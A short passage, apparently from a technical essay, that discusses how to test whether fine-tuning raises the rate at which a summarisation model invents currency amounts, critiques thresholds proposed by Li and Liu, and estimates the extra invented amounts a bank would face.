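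The comparison depends on the passages where only one of the two models invents an amount. If training made no difference, each such passage would be equally likely to count against either model. With five such passages, the probability that all would count against the same model is about 6%, so five against the trained model could still be chance. With six, the probability is about 3%.

Li and Liu suggest rejecting a model that invents currency amounts in 5% or more of its summaries. They consider a model unsuitable for passages without amounts if it invents them in more than 20% of those summaries, and they treat a figure that recurs in more than 10% of outputs as a sign of memorisation. They do not derive these limits from the cost of errors, and 20% is far too lenient for summaries that nobody will check. If the original model invents an amount in 1 of 100 passages and the trained one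 does so in 8, a bank that produces 10,000 such summaries a year would go from about 100 invented amounts to about 800. Training would be worthwhile only if the better format justified the cost of finding them.
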